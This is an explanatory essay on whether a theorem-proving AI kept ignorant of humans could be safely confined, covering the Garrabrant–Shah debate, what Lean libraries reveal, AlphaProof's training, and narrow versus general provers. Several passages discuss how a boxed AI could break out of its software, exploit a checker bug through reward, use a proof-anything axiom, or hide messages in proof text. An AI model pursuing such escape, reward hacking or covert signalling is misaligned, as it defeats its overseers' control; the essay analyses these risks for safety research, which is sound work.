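Theorem proving suits Garrabrant's approach of avoiding human models about as well as any task could, because a kernel can check the results without people. But nobody would then guide the reasoning, and Garrabrant accepted that a system which discovered its own way of thinking could be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant was not sure whether this danger was greater than the danger from human models, but wanted more people to study systems without them, because the two dangers differed in kind and most safety researchers were working on human guidance.

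Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it were ignorant of them, since it would have to understand people to deceive them until it could safely turn on them. Shah's main objection was that a far more intelligent system with goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and turn on them. Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely on such a system forever. Shah still thought human guidance was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as a plan without human models.

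A listener called Gurkenglas raised a difficulty with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, which describes agents in general without mentioning humans. An AI that understood it might attack whoever was running its box without knowing what kind of creature that was. Garrabrant found an AI thinking about agents in general less frightening than one thinking about humans, but still frightening. Shah said that anyone who wanted to exclude dangerous kinds of reasoning should probably exclude this one too, which would mean restricting the AI to only part of mathematics.

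### Could a prover discover the physical world?

Shah's objection assumes that the AI could find out about the outside world once it had a reason to. In a LessWrong discussion, Logan argued that an AI that thinks only about mathematics need not know that there is a real world, because nobody can deduce its existence from first principles. Another participant agreed, provided that the developers censored the training data and disguised the nature of the computer. An AI that specialised in human biology might work out where it was, but one that specialised in mathematics would have too few clues. This participant thought that even computer code could be safe to train on if someone first removed variable names and other hints about the physical universe.

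A critic replied that people cannot keep computers secure against other people, let alone against a superhuman program already running on the machine. An AI would not need to know personal details about anyone to break out of its software, take over its machine and infect a developer's computer when the developer logged in to fix a bug. The critic also doubted that anyone would keep the AI so isolated, because people would want to understand its proofs, which requires far more communication than a yes or a no.

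Logan asked the participant who had suggested censoring the data why the AI should have any data at all. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go and chess without studying human games, and perhaps a prover could learn in a similar way. Logan asked whether the participant thought such a prover would derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the basic rules of the counting numbers, such as that every number has a next one.

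Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a fairly clear answer. To compare two possible worlds, A and B, an AI would calculate:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence in A ÷ probability of the evidence in B)

Suppose the AI is estimating the odds that its makers count in tens rather than eights. There are infinitely many primes in either case, so that fact has probability 1 in both worlds. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and proving the theorem leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of every other consequence of the axioms, so no number of theorems can settle the question.

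But someone also chose which theorems to prove, and that choice can reveal something about the AI's makers. Mathlib contains the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its base-ten digits is. The rule is true everywhere, but makers who count in tens are more likely to write it down. If the AI starts with even odds that its makers count in tens, and thinks such makers are twenty times as likely as others to include the rule, the odds become 20 to 1. The choice of Peano's axioms is weaker evidence, because almost anyone who does mathematics would want to describe the counting numbers.

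Logan is therefore right about the axioms. But the critic's point about software still holds, because an AI can exploit a program without understanding it. Suppose that one attempted proof in a billion crashes the checker in a way that counts as a success. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward, so the system will produce more attempts of that kind, even with no concept of a computer. Taking over a developer's laptop would be much harder, because it would require commands specific to the operating system, which an AI that had seen only arithmetic could find only by chance.

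### What a Lean library gives away

An AI that trains on Lean's libraries would have much more to go on. Because Lean is also a programming language, its standard library includes functions that read files, start other programs and handle dates and time zones. A developer could leave those parts out and keep only the mathematics, but the mathematics also contains clues. Here is the opening of an imaginary file, with a simplified version of a theorem that mathlib's makers keep in an archive beside the main library:

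```lean
/-
Copyright (c) 2024 Ada Example. All rights reserved.
Authors: Ada Example
-/

/-- Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. -/
theorem birthday :
    2 * Fintype.card (Fin 23 ↪ Fin 365)
      < Fintype.card (Fin 23 → Fin 365) := by
```

`Fin 365` is the set of whole numbers from 0 to 364, which stand for the days of the year, and `Fin 23` stands for the people. The right-hand side is the number of ways to give 23 people birthdays, and the left-hand side is twice the number of ways to do so with no two people sharing one. The theorem is that fewer than half of the possibilities have no shared birthday.

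A reader could learn from the copyright notice that the makers have names, number their years and own things. The comment mentions people and birthdays. Kernels don't use any of this, so a censor can delete the notice and the comment and rename the theorem `t1`. Renaming takes more work in a real library, where even a definition can carry a mathematician's name. Mathlib's `Sylow`, for example, is named after a Norwegian who studied groups.

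The numbers 23 and 365 are part of the theorem, so the censor can remove them only by removing the theorem. On its own, 365 would mean little to an AI that had never heard of days or planets. But an AI that found such an oddly specific number in several unrelated places might conclude that it mattered to the makers for some reason outside mathematics.

The choice of topics is even harder to censor. Mathlib defines the cross product, an operation on vectors that physicists use to describe rotation and magnetism in three dimensions. Its inclusion is only weak evidence that Mathlib's makers live in three dimensions, because a product of this kind exists only in three and seven dimensions and might interest a mathematician anywhere. But a library contains thousands of such choices, and many arose from questions about physical space and motion. Deleting every topic with a physical origin would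 remove most of calculus.

An AI could also infer from a library that its makers' computing power is limited and that people don't want to wait indefinitely for a result. Lean measures the work it does on a theorem in units called heartbeats, and normally stops after 200,000. An author who needs more can put a line such as `set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in` above the theorem. A censor could delete the line, but an AI whose own attempts always end after a fixed time could notice the limit directly.

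Even the style of a proof can give clues about who or what wrote it. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) invited comments on a new formalization of the strong prime number theorem. Matthew Ballard remarked on its "monster proof bodies", and Adam Topaz asked how much of the code came from people and how much from a language model. A superintelligence could presumably infer a proof's origin from its style much more successfully than people who know Lean well.

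### How far inference from little data can go

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount from a tiny amount of data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read this as a string of bits. The string nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, so they arrange it in rows and get a kind of picture. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half.

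Ten years later a second picture arrives. It fits one of the two leading theories, in which the pictures show objects in a space with three dimensions of one sort and two of another. After a few more pictures, physicists work out much of how these objects move. Eventually people conclude that they live in a simulation run by rather slow-witted aliens. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access and take over within three days by the aliens' clock.

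The people in the story stand for a boxed AI, and the aliens for its makers. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity a possible theory of gravity by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple. Mathematicians would already have invented the geometry the theory uses, so the AI would only have to connect it to what it saw.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, calls the passage wrong or at least misleading. In the discussion, one participant pointed out that Newton's law of gravity takes far fewer symbols to write than Einstein's equations and is much easier to compute. Anyone simulating an apple falling in a room would use Newton's law. An AI that preferred simple explanations would have little reason to look further, though Yudkowsky had said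 only that it would consider relativity, not prefer it.

In 2022 a member of LessWrong tried something like the story by posting a binary file as an alien message and giving readers two weeks to decode it. Within two days, they had found that the file was a list of numbers in a standard computer format, and that simple arithmetic on earlier numbers produced the later ones. However, they already knew how human computers store numbers, and one reader was disappointed that the encoding was so familiar.

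*Challenge* posed a harder puzzle, which its author expected to be extremely difficult. The program that generated the new file was about as long as the previous program but took nearly ten minutes to run. If each character can be one of 64 symbols, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible programs of 100 characters, which is too many to try them all. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit on inference is that of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation, gives more weight to simple ones, and needs infinite computing power. A superintelligence would have better shortcuts than people do, but nobody knows how much better.

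The story also gives its characters evidence that a prover would lack. The bits they receive form pictures of a physical world, and they already know about physics, evolution and persuasion. A million lines of Lean at 40 characters each would contain 320 million bits, about 76 times as many as the first picture, but nearly all of them would be about mathematics. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. So the argument does not show that an AI, however intelligent, could learn about human beings from the Peano axioms.

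The possibility that the system could infer facts about the physical world is more worrying when people actually use it. A mathematical superintelligence would already have a huge number of theories to match against any physical clue, and useful questions contain such clues. Someone who asks about the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions gives the AI an accurate description of how water moves. From a request for a faster circuit layout, the AI would learn something about the machine it runs on.

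## How AlphaProof works inside Lean

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover for Lean, comes fairly close to the proposal. In the main stage of its training, it attempts millions of proofs, and its only feedback is whether Lean accepts them. In July 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Its developers published the full method in *Nature* sixteen months later, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

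### A game for one player

AlphaProof's design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It treats a proof as a one-player game in which Lean enforces the rules.

A state consists of the available assumptions and remaining goals at a given point in a proof. AlphaProof reads it as text, much as Lean displays it to a person. An action is a single tactic, which AlphaProof writes as text. Each tactic has a reward of −1, and the attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. The return from a state is roughly the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so shorter proofs have higher returns.

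A variant of a small theorem from Lean's tutorial shows the process. As before, `hp` is a proof of *p* and `hq` is a proof of *q*. This time the goal is `q ∧ p ∧ q`, which Lean parses as *q* together with the pair "*p* and *q*".

AlphaProof's neural network reads the goal and suggests six tactics. Suppose that two of them are `exact hp` and `apply And.intro`. Lean rejects the first, because a proof of *p* alone does not prove the goal, and AlphaProof discards it. The second one works, and the proof continues like this:

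| Goal | Tactic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `q ∧ p ∧ q` | `apply And.intro` | Two new goals, `q` and `p ∧ q` |
| `q` | `exact hq` | Proved |
| `p ∧ q` | `apply And.intro` | Two new goals, `p` and `q` |
| `p` | `exact hp` | Proved |
| `q` | `exact hq` | Proved |

The proof has five tactics, but its return is −3. When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof counts only the part with the lowest return, which is the longest branch. Here that branch is the two splits and one `exact`. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages even splits. A theorem might split into two goals of ten steps each, or into goals of one and nineteen steps. Both proofs have the same number of tactics, but the even split has a return of −11 and the uneven one −20.

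Each row of the table then becomes a training example. The network learns to suggest `apply And.intro` more often for goals like `q ∧ p ∧ q`, and to estimate the return from that goal as −3. If a similar goal comes up inside a harder theorem, the network is more likely to suggest a useful tactic straight away.

### Searching for a proof

Harder theorems need a search, because the network's first suggestion is often wrong. With six suggestions at every state, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, ways to choose ten tactics in a row. AlphaProof explores them as a tree, in which each branch is a tactic and leads to a new state. At every state it follows the tactic with the highest score:

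score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (*n* + 1)

*Q* measures how promising the tactic looks. It equals 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, where *k* is the estimated number of steps left, counting this one. A tactic that finishes the goal has a *Q* of 1, and one with a hundred steps left has a *Q* of about 0.37. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics the search has rarely tried. *N* is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this state, and *n* is the number of times it has tried this one. *P* depends on how probable the network considers the tactic, and *c* is a weight that grows slowly as the search returns to the state.

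The settings Hubert and colleagues list flatten *P* almost completely. A tactic to which the network gives a probability of one in a thousand gets about 97 percent as much weight as one with a probability of 1. So the network guides the search mainly through the tactics it suggests and its estimates of the steps remaining. When the search keeps returning to a state that looks promising, the network suggests more tactics there.

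When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search concentrates on whichever part looks hardest, since the proof fails if any part does. Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to a move, AlphaProof can go back to any earlier state, so it keeps growing a single tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

The reward counts tactics and ignores how complicated each one is. AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO, which Hubert and colleagues print in full, has only two. The problem gives four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

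(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) × *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ < 1

The first tactic introduces a standard inequality about averages, which implies that *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The second passes this fact to `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for inequalities, along with some cubes as hints. AlphaProof had to find the right inequality and hints, but `nlinarith` did the remaining algebra.

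### What the network learns from people

The network has 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for a modern language model. Its developers first trained it to predict text in about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of public code and mathematical writing. They repeated this material about fifty times. They left out all Lean code to keep formal proofs of the test problems out of the training data.

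Next they trained it on about 300,000 examples extracted from proofs that people had written for mathlib. Each example paired a state with the tactic that a person used there. From these the network learned Lean's syntax and began to estimate how many steps a proof still needed. This stage took little compute, about ten TPU-days. A TPU-day is one TPU, an AI chip made by Google, running for a day.

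AlphaProof could then start learning from its own attempts, but people had formalized far too few problems for it to attempt. A prover needs a new starting point for each theorem, unlike a chess program, which starts every game from the same position. The developers solved the shortage with autoformalization, in which a machine translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language. They used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's general-purpose language models, as the translator.

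Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used those explanations as a pattern for generating more, which gave the developers about 7,000 training examples for the translator. The translator then practised on problems that already had an expert translation. The developers checked each new translation by having AlphaProof try to prove it equivalent to the expert's. They added the successful translations to the training examples, which eventually numbered about 70,000.

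The finished translator turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Plenty of these statements were wrong. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the translator's single best attempt was right 60 percent of the time overall, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

Mistranslations did little harm in training. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that *n*² > *n* for every whole number above 1, and the translator leaves out "above 1". The new statement is false, since 1² equals 1, but AlphaProof can still learn from disproving it. Mistranslations are much more serious when somebody wants to rely on the theorem.

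### Learning from its own proofs

In the main stage of training, a program called the matchmaker assigns statements to AlphaProof and randomly selects whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. Hubert and colleagues set the chance of each at one half. The matchmaker is more likely to assign new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It rarely reassigns a statement that AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row, and it never reassigns one that AlphaProof has disproved.

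The matchmaker also sets a limit on the length of each search, measured in simulations. Each simulation follows the tree from the original theorem down to a new state. The limit starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17 percent for each recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000.

The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs. The matchmaker counts failed attempts, but they are otherwise discarded. One training example in ten still comes from the human proofs in mathlib, and the other nine come from AlphaProof's own work.

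This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its 80 million statements and needed much less searching. The final version solved about 30 percent of past IMO problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with far more.

### Practising on variants of one problem

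If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem and runs the same training loop on them and the original until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time.

Gemini writes many of the variants of the problem, using patterns from a collection of 791 examples. It may simplify or generalize the problem, propose a useful lemma or look for an analogy. A simpler program makes other variants by changing one assumption or goal at a time. The most promising variants become starting points for more, for up to fifteen rounds.

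The first problem of the 2024 IMO shows why this could help. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number *n*, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋

is a multiple of *n*. The brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even whole numbers. An easy variant might assume that α is a whole number. For *n* = 2 the sum is then 3α, which is even only if α is. A harder variant might ask for a proof that no α strictly between 0 and 2 works. That would be most of the original problem, because subtracting an even number from α makes no difference to the condition. These two variants are invented, but a system that had learned to prove both would be close to a full solution.

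The method requires a lot of compute. In the experiments it used up to 500 TPU-days per problem on average, and it has to start again for each new target unless several targets share a training run.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems, each worth seven points. The developers stopped the main training and fixed all the system's settings before the problems came out. AlphaProof solved three of them, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system that does not use Lean, solved the geometry problem:

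| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof solved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it |

Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the contest's rules and gave each of the four full marks. The total of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five of the 609 human contestants solved it.

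Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of it. AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each of the three problems it solved. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked that the contestants would also have solved far more problems in three days.

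Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Problem 5 was so awkward to formalize that they did not manage it on the first day. The judges had accepted manual translation beforehand, since they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the problems once they were in Lean. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized the three problems that AlphaProof solved, so the experts' help was probably not essential for those three.

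All three of AlphaProof's problems required an answer as well as a proof, and Google DeepMind originally credited AlphaProof with both. According to the *Nature* article, however, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. AlphaProof eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only 7 percent for Problem 6. It then searched for full proofs of the candidates that still seemed promising.

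### Test scores and limits

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalized. MiniF2F contains problems from high-school competitions. Formal-imo has 258 past IMO problems but excludes geometry because mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions. The Putnam set has 189 problems from an American contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | MiniF2F | Formal-imo | Putnam |
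|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The strongest competing system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 88.9 percent of MiniF2F and 5.3 percent of the Putnam problems. The MiniF2F figures are not quite comparable, because DeepMind had corrected mistakes in its copy of the problems.

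AlphaProof gained its last 15 or so percentage points on the IMO problems by using a thousand times as much computing, going from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days per problem. At that rate, the 258 problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main stage of training. Even then, AlphaProof solved only 20 percent of the combinatorics problems, compared with over 70 percent in algebra and number theory.

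To keep the test problems out of the training data, the developers removed any problem that looked too similar to them before translation. Mathlib does not contain the test problems either. The developers acknowledged that the public text from the first stage might include discussions or solutions of older test problems in ordinary language. The 2024 contest is better evidence of how the system performs on unseen problems, since nobody could have published solutions before the training stopped.

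Hubert and colleagues say that competition problems differ from research. Contestants work with a fixed set of concepts, whereas mathematicians often have to invent new ones, and AlphaProof had no way to judge which ideas were interesting. They also thought the cost was probably beyond most university groups.

The system described above dates from 2024, and DeepMind's later provers can do much more. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported that an agent built on large language models had settled 9 of 353 open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The AlphaProof name is now also used for work on practical software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that agents called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the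 main cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal.

### How confined is it?

AlphaProof was built to prove theorems, and nobody presented it as a safety measure. It still meets some of the conditions that a confined prover would need:

| Restriction | AlphaProof |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Weak: it learns from human text at several stages |
| Objective | Strong: only the length of a valid proof counts |
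| Output | Partial: a checker has to accept it, but the whole proof comes out |

AlphaProof departs furthest from the proposal in what it knows. The network was pretrained on public code, which is full of names, dates and comments, and it is unclear how much it learned about people from them. Leaving this stage out might be difficult, since Hubert and colleagues call it "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller supply of formal mathematics. The main stage of training is closer to what Logan had in mind, because the network works only in Lean and learns mostly from its own proofs. But people wrote the original problems, and Gemini, which was trained on text about nearly everything, translated them. Gemini also writes the variants for test-time training, so a developer who wanted a prover ignorant of the world would have to replace Gemini as well.

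AlphaProof has a simple training objective, and no step of the training rewards it for pleasing a person or for any other effect outside Lean. This does not settle whether a system trained this way could still be the kind of agent that raises safety concerns.

AlphaProof acts only by writing tactics, but this restriction is not enough to make it secure. A tactic is a small program, and one of Lean's tactics, `run_tac`, can run almost any code. A secure version of AlphaProof would have to block such commands or isolate the computer that runs them. The developers limited how long a tactic could run and how large its numbers could get, but they describe these limits as ways to keep training fast and stable.

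The developers also introduced a loophole into the training environment. To let AlphaProof work on one goal at a time, the environment temporarily closes the others with an extra axiom that proves anything. If AlphaProof could use this axiom, it could "prove" every theorem in one step, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit. The developers made the axiom private to discourage this. They also ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and checked that it used only Lean's three usual axioms. A confined superintelligence would need the same kind of independent check, because it would be far better at finding loopholes its developers had missed.

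AlphaProof outputs a complete proof in a text file, which leaves far more room for a message than a single bit does. The reward for short proofs removes some of that room, but the search stops at the first proof it finds and doesn't tidy it. In the discussion that Wieser started, Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof of Problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number, by proving it for the first one and then showing that each case leads to the next. Here it did nothing useful, because AlphaProof wrote 12 as 10 + 2, solved the whole problem in the first case, and was left with a trivially true second case.

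Kim Morrison, another Lean user, took the odd style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. The published versions were easier to follow only because DeepMind's Lean experts had added comments. There is no reason to think that the pointless induction was a signal, but Lean would have accepted it even if it had been.

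## Can mathematical ability be separated from general ability?

In 2021 Nate Soares estimated an 85 percent chance that by 2070 someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. One of his reasons was that machines had already overcome most of the obstacles people used to name, such as recognising images and playing Go. He did not consider the theorem provers of 2021 good, but he thought that a good one would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already".

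Soares did not explain why the two should be so close. Perhaps a system needs general knowledge and reasoning to become really good at mathematics. A research-level prover that had learned only mathematics would refute that. Or perhaps getting good at mathematics makes a system good at other things, in which case mathematical training should raise its scores on unrelated tests. The connection could also be looser. The same methods may produce both abilities at about the same time, even though either could exist alone. In that case, a long gap between machines that prove major theorems and machines that can do most other work would count against Soares's view. It is too early to look for such a gap, because machines only began to prove major theorems in 2026.

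The looser connection would leave room for a superintelligence confined to mathematics. Somebody would just have to choose to build it.

### Provers that never read human proofs

A few systems have solved olympiad problems in one branch of mathematics without learning from human proofs. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, whose successor solved the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and lists everything that follows.

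Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle where sides AB and AC are equal. If the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can conclude that the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

Trinh and colleagues trained AlphaGeometry's language model from scratch on millions of theorems and proofs they had generated, because there were far too few existing formal geometry proofs to train it on. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad-level problems.

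Wei, Sun and Wang (2024), in *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations*, did something similar for inequalities. Their system, AIPS, generated 191,643 theorems in eight hours on 32 processors. It learned from a sample of those theorems which intermediate steps look promising, then solved 10 of 20 olympiad-level problems. One of the theorems it generated became a problem in a major city's 2024 contest.

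These systems were trained without human proofs, but their makers built much human mathematics into them. The AIPS engine included dozens of rules and theorems, among them several inequalities that contestants memorize. It worked only with three or four variables, and AlphaGeometry worked only in plane geometry.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, a system that started with much less. It had only the axioms of a subject and a language model with random settings. The model invents conjectures and tries to prove them. At first it would write nothing but gibberish, so a program rules out every symbol that could not continue a meaningful statement. After "*n* +", for example, the model might write another number but not an equals sign. Easy conjectures teach Minimo less as it improves, so it aims for ones it can only just prove. It taught itself this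 way in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

A conjecture can be true and hard to prove but still useless, so *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* adds a test of usefulness to Minimo's training. A theorem counts as useful if later proofs reuse it or if it makes other proofs easier to find.

Minimo is similar to the prover Logan had in mind, one that would learn from the Peano axioms alone. Minimo shows that a machine can begin to learn mathematics with no knowledge of people or the physical world. But its theorems are elementary, and no system of this kind has come close to research-level mathematics.

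### What reading added

Polu and Sutskever (2020), at OpenAI, measured how much a prover improves when it is first trained on other text. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, they trained language models to write proofs in Metamath, a formal language with much smaller steps than Lean's. Even proving 3 + 2 = 5 takes several steps. A prover can use the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C, with 3 + 2 as A and 5 as C, but it has to come up with an expression for B, such as 4 + 1. Mechanical search has trouble finding such expressions, and Polu and Sutskever hoped that language models would be better at it.

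They trained some models only on Metamath proofs. They pretrained the others, which means that these models learned to predict ordinary text before they saw any proofs. The table gives the share of about 1,000 unseen theorems that each model proved:

| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| General web pages | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web pages, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
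| Web pages, then mathematics and code | 34.8% | 42.6% |

Training on general web pages raised the larger model's score by eight percentage points and the smaller one's by a little over three. Models trained without them would probably not have caught up with more practice on the same proofs, because Polu and Sutskever stopped training each model when it no longer improved on proofs it had not seen.

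Recipes and sports news contain no set theory, so it is not obvious why pretraining on them should help a model with formal reasoning. Polu and Sutskever suggested that pretraining develops features that are useful for such reasoning. They granted that most of these features could be shallow and purely syntactic, perhaps matching brackets or copying a long expression correctly. But pretraining on mathematical text helped more than pretraining on code alone, which they took as a sign that some features were more elaborate.

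The experiment doesn't show that a prover needs training on text about the world, because Polu and Sutskever did not test a model pretrained only on mathematics. Every pretrained model was trained on general web pages first.

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) came closer to that test. They trained a prover from scratch on ten billion tokens of web text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from mathlib. They trained it further by having it attempt proofs of about 97,000 machine-translated statements, using a search modelled on AlphaProof's. It proved 50.8 percent of the test problems in MiniF2F, the high-school set on which AlphaProof scored over 96 percent.

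However, NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, and Kripner and Straka did not train a second version on general text for comparison. NanoProof's lower score may be due to this smaller amount of computing power rather than its narrow training data.

### Specialised provers with general ancestors

Most of the stronger Lean provers began as general language models that their developers then trained further on proofs. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the base model behind several open provers took about a thousand times as much computing as all of NanoProof.

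A specialised prover can still be small. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 4 billion parameters that proved 86.1 percent of MiniF2F in up to 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4 percent. But the small prover was trained on about 800,000 verified examples produced by other language models, so it owes much of its ability to larger and more general systems. When Leang and colleagues altered the test problems slightly, every prover they tried did worse, which suggests that the original scores depended partly on familiarity with the problems.

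The best-known commercial provers are harder to describe as narrow, because they reason in ordinary language as well as in Lean. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses one model to turn an ordinary-language proof into a sketch made of lemmas, and another to prove the lemmas in Lean. Achim, Best and colleagues introduced the prover Aristotle in *Aristotle* (2025). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fine-tuned model that searches for proofs with help from a separate informal reasoning process. Axiom Math bases its AxiomProver on autoformalization, as Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang explain in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026). AxiomProver accepts problems in ordinary or formal language, and writes its own formal version of the statement as well as the proof.

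| Prover | What it builds on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | A network trained from scratch on mathematical text and mathlib | 50.8% of MiniF2F |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on examples from other language models | 93.0% of MiniF2F, and 93 of 672 problems from past Putnam contests |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Language models that plan in ordinary language and prove lemmas in Lean | 11 of 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam |
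| Aristotle | A fine-tuned search model with informal reasoning | Gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad |
| AxiomProver | Autoformalization | 12 of 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam |

AlphaProof solved 56 percent of its own set of Putnam problems. The results in the table come from different tests with different amounts of computing, so they give only a rough ranking. But the only prover in the table that started from scratch is the weakest.

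Specialised provers have also done some research. In *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), AxiomProver proved a new theorem in number theory from a statement in ordinary language. The Lean file has about 3,500 lines, and over 1,000 of them prove a classical result the theorem depends on. The proof did not resemble the argument in the paper.

Long projects have been harder for them. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compares Aristotle with a newer system, also called LeanMarathon, on the task of formalizing two research papers. After more than 40 hours on the first paper, Aristotle had written 751 lines, with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in the two deepest parts of the argument. On the second, it wrote 24 lines in 24 hours, with one theorem and no proof of it. LeanMarathon finished both papers, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. An earlier version of its harness, the software that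 divides up the work and keeps track of it, had stalled with 26 proofs missing. So a system's ability to do mathematics on this scale depends partly on project management.

### What general-purpose models did

Specialised systems were ahead in 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad. Google DeepMind was also testing a version of Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language, but described its results only as promising.

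By the 2025 Olympiad, neither approach had a clear lead. An advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard without a formal language. Aristotle also reached it, and the system in *Seed-Prover* (2025) proved five of the six problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in early 2026 that basically every leading general model had earned a gold in that contest.

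General models moved ahead on open problems in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes unpublished research-level problems, up from 15 percent for GPT-5 and 4 percent for o3-mini, according to Ju and colleagues. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about arrangements of points on a plane. Many mathematicians consider this the first major breakthrough by an AI, according to the Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*.

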